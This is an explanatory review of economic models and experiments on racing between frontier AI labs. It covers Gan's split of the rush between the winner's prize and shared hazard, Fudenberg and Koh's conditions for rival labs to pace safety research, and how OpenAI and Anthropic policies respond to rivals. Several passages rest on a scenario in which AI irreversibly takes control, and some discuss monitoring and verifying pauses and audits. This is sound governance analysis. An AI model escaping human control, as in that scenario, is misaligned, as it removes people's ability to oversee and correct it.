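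In the model, a firm can also gain by committing itself to caution. If one of the two firms in the example commits to spending only 10 percent on speed, its rival's best reply is to cut its own fraction from 20 to about 15.5 percent, and the chance of disaster falls from 20 to 13 percent. The committed firm's payoff rises from 20 to 22, while the rival's rises to 38. Once the rival has slowed, however, the committed firm would do best to go back up to about 18 percent, so an announcement that it could quietly abandon would not persuade the rival to slow down.

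According to the paper, a public AI project that put safety ahead of speed is another policy that can help in some circumstances. In the example, the effect depends on whether the project replaces a private firm or joins the race as an extra competitor. If it replaces one of the two firms and spends 10 percent on speed, the result is the same as in the commitment case, and the private rival slows down. If it instead joins both firms, with resources equal to theirs, and spends 5 percent on speed, the private firms raise the share they spend on speed from 20 to 21 percent because they have one more competitor to take wins from. The chance of disaster still falls, but only to about 19 percent, and only because the cautious project sometimes wins.

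### When cheaper compute buys safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what happens when the price of compute changes. Developers in the model split their spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. The paper computes the equilibrium numerically for different prices and subsidies.

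They find that, when developers are alike, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer if and only if performance scales up faster than safety as a developer spends more. Suppose that doubling a lab's compute doubles its performance but improves its safeguards by only 40 percent. If the price of compute halves and every lab buys twice as much, no lab gains on any other, but all of their models move further ahead of their safeguards. A higher price would reverse this. If safety scaled faster instead, for instance because labs could automate most of the checking, a higher price would reduce safety more than performance and make the outcome less safe.

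This condition concerns the technology, whereas the previous model's condition concerned the number of firms. Both matter to someone considering export controls or a tax on compute. Nobody seems to have measured how safety scales with spending at a frontier lab. Anthropic's remark that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips suggests that cheap compute mostly helps capability, but the growing use of AI agents as safety researchers would weaken that inference.

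Subsidies give less intuitive results. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can push the probability of disaster as low as one likes. Armstrong and colleagues' public-information case helps to explain why, since a developer far ahead of the runner-up can be careful without losing its lead. Jensen and colleagues also find that subsidising the more safety-conscious developer is typically better for safety than subsidising its competitors if it takes safety much more seriously than they do, but often worse if it takes safety only somewhat more seriously. A government that wanted to back the most responsible lab would need to know how much more responsible it was, and a lab hoping for the subsidy would have a strong incentive to exaggerate its commitment to safety.

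### When safety doesn't cost speed

All of these models assume that a lab must give up speed to improve safety. They leave out customers, so the resources can't come from anywhere else. A real lab can instead take compute from serving customers, as in Gan's comparison, but this may only work temporarily, since worse service reduces revenue, and revenue helps fund the next model.

Competition may also encourage safety work, because customers reward some kinds of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and expects fierce competition to lead to a good deal of safety spending for many types of accident. Someone made a similar point in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the 2013 paper: a team that wants its AI to be effective in the real world has to make it safe in at least some respects.

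The 2013 model can accommodate this with one change. Suppose that for every unit of speed a team gives up for safety, customers attracted by the safer product bring back a fraction *b*. When no team knows any capability, the equilibrium safety level becomes

*q* = *m* / (*e* × *n* × (1 − *b*)).

The four teams in the top row of the earlier table faced a 50 percent chance of disaster. If customers covered half the cost of safety (*b* = 0.5), all four would choose complete safety. Customers can therefore stop a race to the bottom without covering the whole cost, at least when there aren't too many teams or too much hostility between them.

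But the model describes safety with a single number, and customers reward only the kinds of safety they can notice. If *b* is high for wrong answers and embarrassing outbursts but close to zero for catastrophes no customer has seen, competition reduces those everyday failures but still takes resources from preventing catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* draws this distinction. It argues that frontier companies neglect forward-looking research to understand and reduce catastrophic risks, and cites a growing number of reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. It says this research might serve a company's long-term interests, but the race for market dominance imposes short-term constraints, especially on start-ups under pressure to increase revenue quickly.

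The type of customer also matters. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that works on national security, expects government and business buyers to be more risk-averse than consumers, who often can't judge how safe a product is and may not bear the harm if it goes wrong. It also describes a market in which a lab is its own only customer, using its models internally and earning from them indirectly. CNAS warns that governments will find the resulting risks of misuse and misalignment hard to manage.

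## How much of the rush comes from the prize and how much from shared risk

The models in the last section give labs two reasons to go faster than they would if they decided together. A faster lab is more likely to win the prize, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. A government could, for instance, weaken the first reason by making first place less valuable, or the second by making labs pay for more of the harm they risk. To choose between them, it would want to know how much of the rush each reason explains. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work this out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

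### A scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe

The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation published in August 2026. The scenario covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do all of a lab's programming and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, takeoff takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance might fall to around 40 percent. The group gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and how hard it is to make AI safe. Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and repeats the main calculations with 25 percent.

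In Gan's model, half of the danger comes from having a capable model in use and builds up month by month. The other half comes from training a stronger model and depends on how much capability the lab gains, however long that takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both kinds of danger from then on. The *hazard* is the chance per month of losing control, given that it hasn't happened yet. The cumulative hazard *H* is the sum of the hazard over the whole takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75 percent probability corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

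Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but the lab also spends more months with a dangerous model in use. The benefit outweighs the cost here largely because Gan assumes that safety research is productive enough for a 12-month pause at the start to cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, delay would only add danger, and neither a racing lab nor a regulator in the model would slow down.

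### The point at which a lab stops accelerating

Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on research and keeps that share for the whole takeoff period. Safety work gets a fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any lab leaves every lab with nothing. Otherwise each lab has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it.

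The result uses five symbols:

- *N* is the number of labs, which is 3 in the main case.
- *r* is the discount rate, the rate at which a payoff loses value to a lab by coming later. Gan assumes 0.25 percent a month.
- κ (kappa) measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan uses a κ of 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.
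- π is the prize as a fraction of everything the labs stand to own at the end, or Π / (Π + *NB*). Gan assumes one half.
- *V* is the value of a month, meaning the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if development takes one month longer. When the risk is 75 percent, a *V* of 8.3 percent means that an extra month would bring it down to about 73 percent.

Suppose three labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month earlier. Getting its payoff sooner is worth 0.25 percent to it. Its chance of winning the prize rises from 33.3 to about 35 percent, which raises the expected value of its prize and business together by 2.5 percent. The total gain is 2.75 percent. Against this, its extra speed makes catastrophe more likely, but it runs only one of the three development programmes, so it adds only a third of the hazard that would result if all three labs sped up. It keeps accelerating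 until *V*/3 reaches 2.75 percent. In symbols,

*V* / *N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π / *N*,

and multiplying by *N* gives

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Now suppose that a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that is best for the labs jointly. Nobody gets ahead, so speed no longer improves anyone's chance of the prize, and the rule takes account of all the hazard instead of a third of it. The labs then stop accelerating where

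*V* = *r*.

With Gan's numbers, the racing labs stop at 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, and the common rule stops at 0.25 percent. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if it removes 33 times as much hazard as the common rule requires. In the scenario, *V* rises with the research share because a lab already going slowly has accumulated more safety knowledge and has less danger left to remove, so a higher stopping point means a faster race.

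Racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, finish takeoff in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they would use 0.06 percent, take 69 months and face a 6 percent chance. Capability research would still progress because compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so after 69 months 0.06 percent of it is more than a lab's entire starting stock. The 6 percent figure therefore depends on almost six years of exponential growth in compute. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, for example because of foreign competitors, the labs' best common share would be 7.7 percent and the risk would fall only to 47 percent.

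Nobody has measured κ. Gan assumes that racing labs choose a 50 percent research share and calculates that *V* is 8.3 percent at that share. Impatience and ignored risk supply 0.75 points of this, and Gan sets κ so that the prize supplies the other 7.5. The calculation does show that impatience and ignored risk alone can't explain such a fast race if the danger is as great as the scenario assumes. The resulting κ is not extreme, since it implies that a lab a year ahead of two level rivals would win the prize 55 percent of the time.

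But labs might also race because they think the danger is much smaller. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent, *V* at the 50 percent share would be 0.63 percent, which is below 0.75, so labs would go at least that fast even with no prize. Gan puts the crossover at a risk of about 11.8 percent. Surveys of AI researchers cited in the paper give medians of 5 to 10 percent, although those answers don't assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than the scenario's figure. A lab's speed depends on the risk its own leaders believe in. If they are more optimistic than the AI Futures Project, Gan's method attributes to the prize some of the speed that comes from their optimism.

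### Two, three and four labs

Adding labs raises the stopping point, because each lab then considers a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from.

| | Value of a month at which labs stop accelerating | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
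| Four labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more firms meant more risk, but their firms shared a fixed pool of resources, while each new lab in Gan's model brings its own compute. Gan also assumes that, at any given speed, four labs are no more dangerous in total than two, which isolates the effect of competition. If each new lab added its own danger instead, the prize's part of the stopping point would be highest with three labs, and research shares could fall as more labs entered. Total risk would still rise with each lab added, up to five, the largest number tested.

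The model also leaves out customer revenue, because a lab's payoff consists entirely of what it owns at the end. The labs in the four-lab row can therefore put 95 percent of their compute into research and 5 percent into safety, leaving none to serve customers. A real lab needs revenue, so the jump from 50 to 95 percent overstates how fast four labs would go, although the reasons for going faster would remain.

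### Which force to remove first

To divide the blame between the prize and the ignored risk, Gan removes one at a time from the three-lab race.

| | Value of a month at which labs stop accelerating | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard that its own research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
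| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The gap in risk between racing and the common rule is 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which closes 63 points, or about 91 percent of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and ending the contest then closes the remaining 27 points, or about 39 percent of the gap.

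The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every private gain from speed, including its better odds of the prize, were three times as large. Removing either force therefore removes much of the other's effect. Averaging the two orders attributes 65 percent of the rush to the prize, but that is only a convention for splitting a joint effect.

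When the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the prize explains 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second, for an average of 44 percent. Making labs count the hazard they create would close 80 percent of the gap by itself, more than ending the contest would. When the full-speed risk is 75 percent, ending the contest is the much better single remedy. So a government that could do only one of these things would need to know roughly how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is, which is what people disagree about most.

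Gan's common rule maximises only the labs' joint payoff, so it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to other people and the benefits that earlier AI would bring them. Counting the harm would favour going even slower, and counting the benefits would favour going faster.

### Publishing capability findings

In Gan's model, labs would also slow to the speed of the common rule if each published its capability findings immediately. Because they would all work from the same knowledge, a lab that did more research would advance its rivals as much as itself and couldn't get ahead. Its contribution would also change the arrival date and the shared danger in the same proportion, so it would weigh the whole hazard against the whole benefit of arriving sooner when deciding how much to contribute. The stopping point would be *V* = *r*, as under the common rule, even though nobody had limited anyone's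 research share.

Publication has to be complete and immediate for this to work. If a lab can publish six months late, it has a six-month head start, and some of the competition returns. Keeping any research private has the same effect. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use published findings. It also leaves out misuse, because Gan takes the danger to be AI escaping human control. A method that helps five labs catch up with one another may also help people who want to do harm. Armstrong and colleagues recommended sharing discoveries to reduce enmity between teams, but their teams would still have had separate projects and could still have tried to win.

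The AI Futures Project proposes a narrower use of publication, in which labs would spend at least 25 percent of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. Regulators would then only need to check that the work was public, not decide whether each project counted as safety or capability research. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. The group concedes that labs might keep their best production code out of these experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant to the models it is meant to protect. It suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent and raising it if the results are good.

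### What a required safety share achieves

Gan tests what happens if a government raises every lab's safety share but leaves the research share alone:

| Safety share | Research share chosen by racing labs | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance of catastrophe under the common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

More safety research makes a given speed less dangerous, so an extra month of delay removes less hazard. But the prize is worth as much as before, and the stopping point is still 8.3 percent. The labs therefore speed up until a month of delay again removes that much hazard, or until they run out of compute. At a 25 percent safety share they run out, because safety and research together use all of it, again leaving none for customers.

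If the labs had kept their research share at 50 percent while raising safety to 25 percent, Gan's formulas would give a risk of about 46 percent instead of 53.6 percent. By racing harder, they lose roughly a quarter of the benefit of the extra safety research. The risk is still well below 75 percent, so the result supports limiting speed in addition to requiring safety research.

The AI Futures Project's proposal would do both. Besides the 25 percent for safety, it would require labs to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers, leaving 5 percent for capability research. With those shares, Gan's formulas give a risk of about 12 percent. A 5 percent research share with the usual 5 percent for safety gives about 40 percent, so the two requirements achieve much more together than either does alone. This calculation assumes that safety work doesn't advance capability,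 though the AI Futures Project expects that it would to some extent. In the calculation, the takeoff period also becomes about 15 months longer, while the group thinks China would need only about a year to catch up if American labs stopped.

Labs in Gan's first model don't choose how much compute to put into safety. If they could, they would move all their customer compute into it, because the model gives them no reward for serving customers and safety research protects their final payoff. Gan holds the safety share fixed to prevent this. So the table shows what labs do when someone else sets their safety share, but not whether competition would lead them to cut it, which was the central question in the models of the last section.

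### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, particularly where they could help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor will assess it, and a committee of the board will receive both their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies did not agree on a single testing method, and the government has not appointed a common auditor.

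The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by arriving early. The previous table gives an idea of how much audits could help if they lead labs to do more safety research. If audits instead made safety research more productive, racing labs in the model would again speed up and lose between 26 and 34 percent of the improvement. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories think "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Doing so would make the audits compulsory but still let each lab choose its own speed.

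A voluntary promise to go slower would not be enough either. If one of the three labs adopted the common rule's research share on its own, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk would fall to 57 percent, a drop about 27 percent as large as if the rule bound all three labs.

Gan may underrate the audits, because they could affect speed directly. In Gan's model, audit findings cannot change when a lab arrives, because safety research only adds to a stock of knowledge. A board committee that took the accord seriously, however, could hold back a model until the company had fixed whatever the auditor found. But the companies did not agree to make audit results public, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a committee ever delays a model.

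### Whether customers or research should pay

Gan's other paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where extra safety compute should come from. It uses the same scenario but replaces the race with a regulator in charge of a single lab, and it also counts what customers lose. The regulator minimizes risk within two limits. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late, a limit that stands in for the threat of a rival catching up. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of average service. Gan assumes that this value rises with the square root of compute, so doubling it takes four times as much compute.

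If all the extra compute for safety comes from customers at a constant rate, their share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent and the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. Research stays at 50 percent, no capability is delayed, and the risk falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. Gan then finds that taking one more percentage point for safety from capability research instead of from customers removes 25 percent more hazard, but delays better models and moves the end of the takeoff period back by about 0.11 months.

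The end date matters to customers because the lab will then have no more need for capability research, so customers could take over the half of its compute that research had been using. How much they lose by waiting depends on how much of it they can use. If they can use everything that isn't needed for safety, their share jumps from 35.2 to 95 percent, and the value of the service rises by a factor of √(0.95 / 0.352), or 1.64. If they can use no more than the original 45 percent, perhaps because the freed chips are suited only to training, it rises by a factor of 1.13. In Gan's calculation the two sources cost the same when the factor is 1.343. Since the square root of the customer share divided by 0.352 must equal 1.343, the break-even share is

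0.352 × 1.343² = 0.635, or 63.5 percent.

If customers could use more than 63.5 percent of compute once the takeoff period ends, finishing that period is valuable to them, and the compute for extra safety research should come from their share alone. If they could use less, some should come from capability research as well. Taking compute from customers reduces cumulative hazard by 0.084 for each unit of service they lose. Taking it from capability research reduces the hazard by 0.062 per unit of lost service if customers could use all the compute freed when the period ends, and by 0.111 if they could use none of it.

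The 63.5 percent figure depends heavily on the assumptions. When the regulator lets customers lose about 30 percent of their services instead of 11.5, taking compute from research does less harm than taking it from customers, whatever they could use later, because each further cut does more harm when customers have little left. The same is true if the lab starts with more than 64 percent of its compute in research, because each percentage point taken is then a smaller fraction of its research compute and causes less delay. Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 that in its case the compute should come from research. But the part of Anthropic's compute bill that did not go to paying customers, at least 73 percent, includes free users and internal use, so its research share could be below 64 percent.

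The square root is also an assumption, and no one has measured how the value of AI services rises with compute. If the value rose with the fourth root, the threshold would be 240 percent. Customers can't use more than 100 percent of the compute, so compute should always be taken from research. If the value rose with the three-quarters power, the threshold would be 43 percent, and compute should be taken from customers even if they could use none of the compute freed from research. Gan cites short-run estimates of demand for AI services that imply quickly diminishing value, which favours taking compute from research, but demand may respond more over longer periods. A regulator could not apply the 63.5 percent directly, but it could ask how much compute a particular lab's customers would be able to use if the lab had less research to do, which is the quantity the threshold applies to.

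### Why early safety spending goes further

The regulator can reduce the risk much more, with no further loss to customers, by changing only when the lab does its safety research. A lab with a constant safety share of 14.8 percent has a 57.7 percent risk. If it instead starts at 25.8 percent and returns to 5 percent after about 12 of the 18 months, customers lose the same total value of services, but the risk falls to 52.1 percent. The best plan Gan found with twelve stages instead of two starts with more than a third of compute in safety and lowers the risk to 51 percent. This plan never slows research, and allowing cuts to research would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point.

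Early safety research is worth more because it lowers the danger of every later model. It also takes less service away from customers, because installed compute is small and models are weaker at the start, so each percentage point of compute provides less service than it would a year later. The ratio of safety's share of compute to customers' share should therefore fall by at least 10.5 percent a month for as long as neither share hits a limit.

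This result depends on some favourable assumptions. In the model, safety knowledge grows with the share of compute that goes to safety research, so using 10 percent of a small stock for safety adds as much knowledge as using 10 percent of a stock four times the size. If larger amounts of compute produced more safety knowledge, waiting would look better. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, perhaps because AI still under control can then help make its successors safe. If the danger continued afterwards, a constant plan with the same budget would leave the risk at more than 99 percent.

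The AI Futures Project is more interested in gaining time at the end of the takeoff period. It objects that fixed limits on research compute add most of their extra months at low levels of capability, when going too fast is less risky and AI is less useful for safety research. In the scenario Gan built from the project's example, stronger models make capability research ten times as productive by the end, but don't make safety research any more productive. For safety spending to move later, the productivity of safety research would have to more than triple during the takeoff period, and even that might not be enough. If AI systems speed up safety research nearly as much as Gan assumes they speed up capability research, much of the case for spending early could disappear.

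## When rival labs slow down and when they do not

In the models so far, each lab chooses a speed and keeps to it. Real labs watch one another, and a lab may slow down because its rival has, or speed up again because its rival hasn't. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit and can respond to each other this way will hold back without a government forcing them to.

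### Racing and pacing

A firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The *safety threshold* represents the level of capability that safety researchers and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike at any time while the more capable firm is above the threshold, but not otherwise. The hazard stays level or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firm pauses while above the threshold, the danger remains until the threshold catches up.

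Each unit of capability a firm gains raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at α − β a year. Firms discount future profit at a rate *r*.

Suppose both firms stand exactly at the threshold. They can *pace*, meaning that both advance at speed *g* and run no risk. Their profits then grow at *g*(α − β), and a profit stream that starts at 1 a year is worth

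1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both race instead, profits grow at the full α − β, but the firms leave the threshold behind. In the simplest case, the hazard jumps to a constant λ as soon as they do. It then works like extra discounting, since each year's profit arrives only if no disaster has come first, and the stream is worth

1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger. The *r* cancels, which leaves

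λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the hazard that firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. If *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, profits grow by 20 percent a year in a race and by 10 percent when the firms pace. The cutoff is therefore a hazard of 0.1, or slightly less than a 10 percent chance of disaster each year. With *r* = 0.3, pacing is worth 5 times current annual profit, while racing is worth 6.7 times if the hazard is 0.05 and 3.3 times if it is 0.2.

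When the hazard rises with distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh use the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth the same to the firms, and the cutoff does not change.

The cutoff can be high because the firms count only their own lost profits. At a hazard of 0.09, both would rather race, even though the race has a 59 percent chance of ending in disaster within ten years. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they gave any weight to harm to others.

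### Slowing together and slowing alone

Below the cutoff, no agreement to pace can last. A firm that races sets the frontier, so it faces the same danger whether or not its rival races, and it earns at least as much if its rival holds back. It is therefore guaranteed at least the payoff from both firms racing, which is higher than the payoff from pacing.

Above the cutoff, a firm's best choice depends largely on what its rival will do. Suppose a firm at the threshold has a small lead and its rival will race regardless. If the leader slows down for a while, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α and gets nothing back through β, because the rival's capability is the same either way. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, which keep α − β at 0.2, this second cutoff is 0.25.

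| Effective hazard | Is permanent racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Yes | No |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.25 | No | Yes |

The middle row shows the trust problem from the first section, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lowered the payoff for racing alone. Both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, so the range in which expectations decide the outcome widens as each firm loses more from its rival's progress. Even a small loss can deter a firm from slowing down. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, which is still enough reason to race.

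In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the firm behind races to catch up, and then both advance at the pace of safety research. This means the leader gives up its lead, which is a major concession for a company. If its models are already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader never stops, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and expose it to danger in the meantime. Restraint therefore has to begin before models get that far ahead.

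The threat of racing can also keep the firms pacing. Each paces for as long as the other always has, and races forever after any departure. For moderate hazards, this works whenever both prefer pacing to racing. But the firms may cooperate for profit in ways that are less safe. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.15, the firms take turns at risky development in some equilibria, and both earn more than they would by pacing.

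Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.10 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.10. The model takes *g* as given, but real labs partly determine it by how much safety research they do. A lab that raised *g* through its own research would make restraint easier for its rival as well as for itself, which gives each lab a reason to leave that research to the other.

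### Models that rivals can't see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm knows exactly how capable the other is. In practice, labs use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which a new model becomes visible, and starts to bring in profit and risk, only after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks the agreement can then race unseen for the length of the lag, and it keeps the lead it has built up when its rival finds out and starts racing too.

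The paper gives a formula for the longest lag at which pacing can survive. Putting in the same numbers as before gives:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |

Above 0.25, pacing can last at any lag, since each firm prefers to be at the threshold whatever the other does. Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is just high enough to make restraint worthwhile. The lags depend on the rates chosen for the example, so doubling α, β, *r* and the hazard would halve each lag.

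Openness could make the race more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but it helps in Fudenberg and Koh's, because a firm has a reason to behave if its rival can see what it does and respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the delay before rivals see what they are doing by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, track their internal models. METR tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

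The earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race in which a firm that stops can't start again. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If each firm also learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which both keep going in the hope that the other will stop first.

Monitoring may also get harder during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) discusses a pause agreed between the United States and China, but the same problem would apply to companies. Compute keeps growing while development is paused, so a cheater needs less time to make a secret advance. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a lab that paused for a year would have four times as many chips at the end. A training run that would have taken eight months before the pause might then take two, leaving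 inspectors a quarter of the time to notice it. Both sides will accept only so much monitoring, so the agreement can fail even if neither has become less willing to cooperate.

### An experiment with paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar race. They paired volunteers recruited online and asked each to run a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player chose. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

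The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair.

Even at 90 percent, players had a strong incentive to edge ahead. If both players choose Safe throughout a nine-round game, each gets 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright with a 10 percent risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points.

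The researchers preregistered two main hypotheses: that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a player's taste for gambles would predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time under both maximums. The researchers then added the 10 percent version, in which players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

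The better-known results come from analyses devised afterwards, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. If the rival had just played Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. A second regression, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, found a weaker link among players who had just played Safe, and that link narrowly missed statistical significance.

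The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect is significant at the 5 percent level in one version of the main regression (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is the opposite, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

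Paid volunteers can show whether people tend to match a rival's risks when the stakes and rules are the same for everyone, but not how a board would weigh a delay that cost billions of dollars. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the winner, so players didn't have the reason to hold back that firms have in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which is to avoid a shared disaster. Players also saw each other's choices after every round, while a lab may learn about a rival's new model months after training. Every player had a rival, so there was no comparison group without competition. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their regressions don't show that one player's choice caused the other's.

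The matching is still consistent with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument about states. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but say this certainty is misplaced, partly because a country's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race too.

### What labs have promised about their rivals

Some labs have written policies that let their safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards the company requires before it releases models with dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised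 to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The clause resembles the matching in the experiment, but with some restrictions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a threat to match a rival's racing can keep both firms careful, but only if the rival sees the threat and values what it would lose. A small developer that never expected OpenAI's restraint to last has little reason to care about the clause, yet its careless release could still lead OpenAI to loosen its rules.

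Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company, regardless of what other labs did, never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). According to Semafor, an executive explained that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic later called for the option of a pause (Fortune, 2026).

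*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives two further reasons. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others went on, less responsible developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

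This last point exposes a weakness in Fudenberg and Koh's theory, which assumes that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. A real lab has to judge for itself whether its model has crossed the threshold, and the worse the consequences of crossing it would be for the lab, the more tempted it is to judge leniently. A rival could see the lab's models and still not know whether the lab was keeping its promise.

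The new policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic went further in June 2026, saying that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Irish Times (2026) reported its warning that slowing alone, or with poor coordination, could backfire if less cautious developers kept going. The company expected to join a pause if there were a way to verify it and other developers at or near the frontier joined too. Gizmodo called this a halfhearted commitment, but it is roughly what a sincere firm in the middle row of the table would say, because such a firm will slow down if the others do and it can check that they have.

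### The call to pace the frontier

Employees made a similar request that summer in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter dated July that urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI. By mid-September 2026, 1,386 people working at frontier AI companies had signed it. They were asking for a way for each developer to see what the others are doing, which the theory treats as missing.

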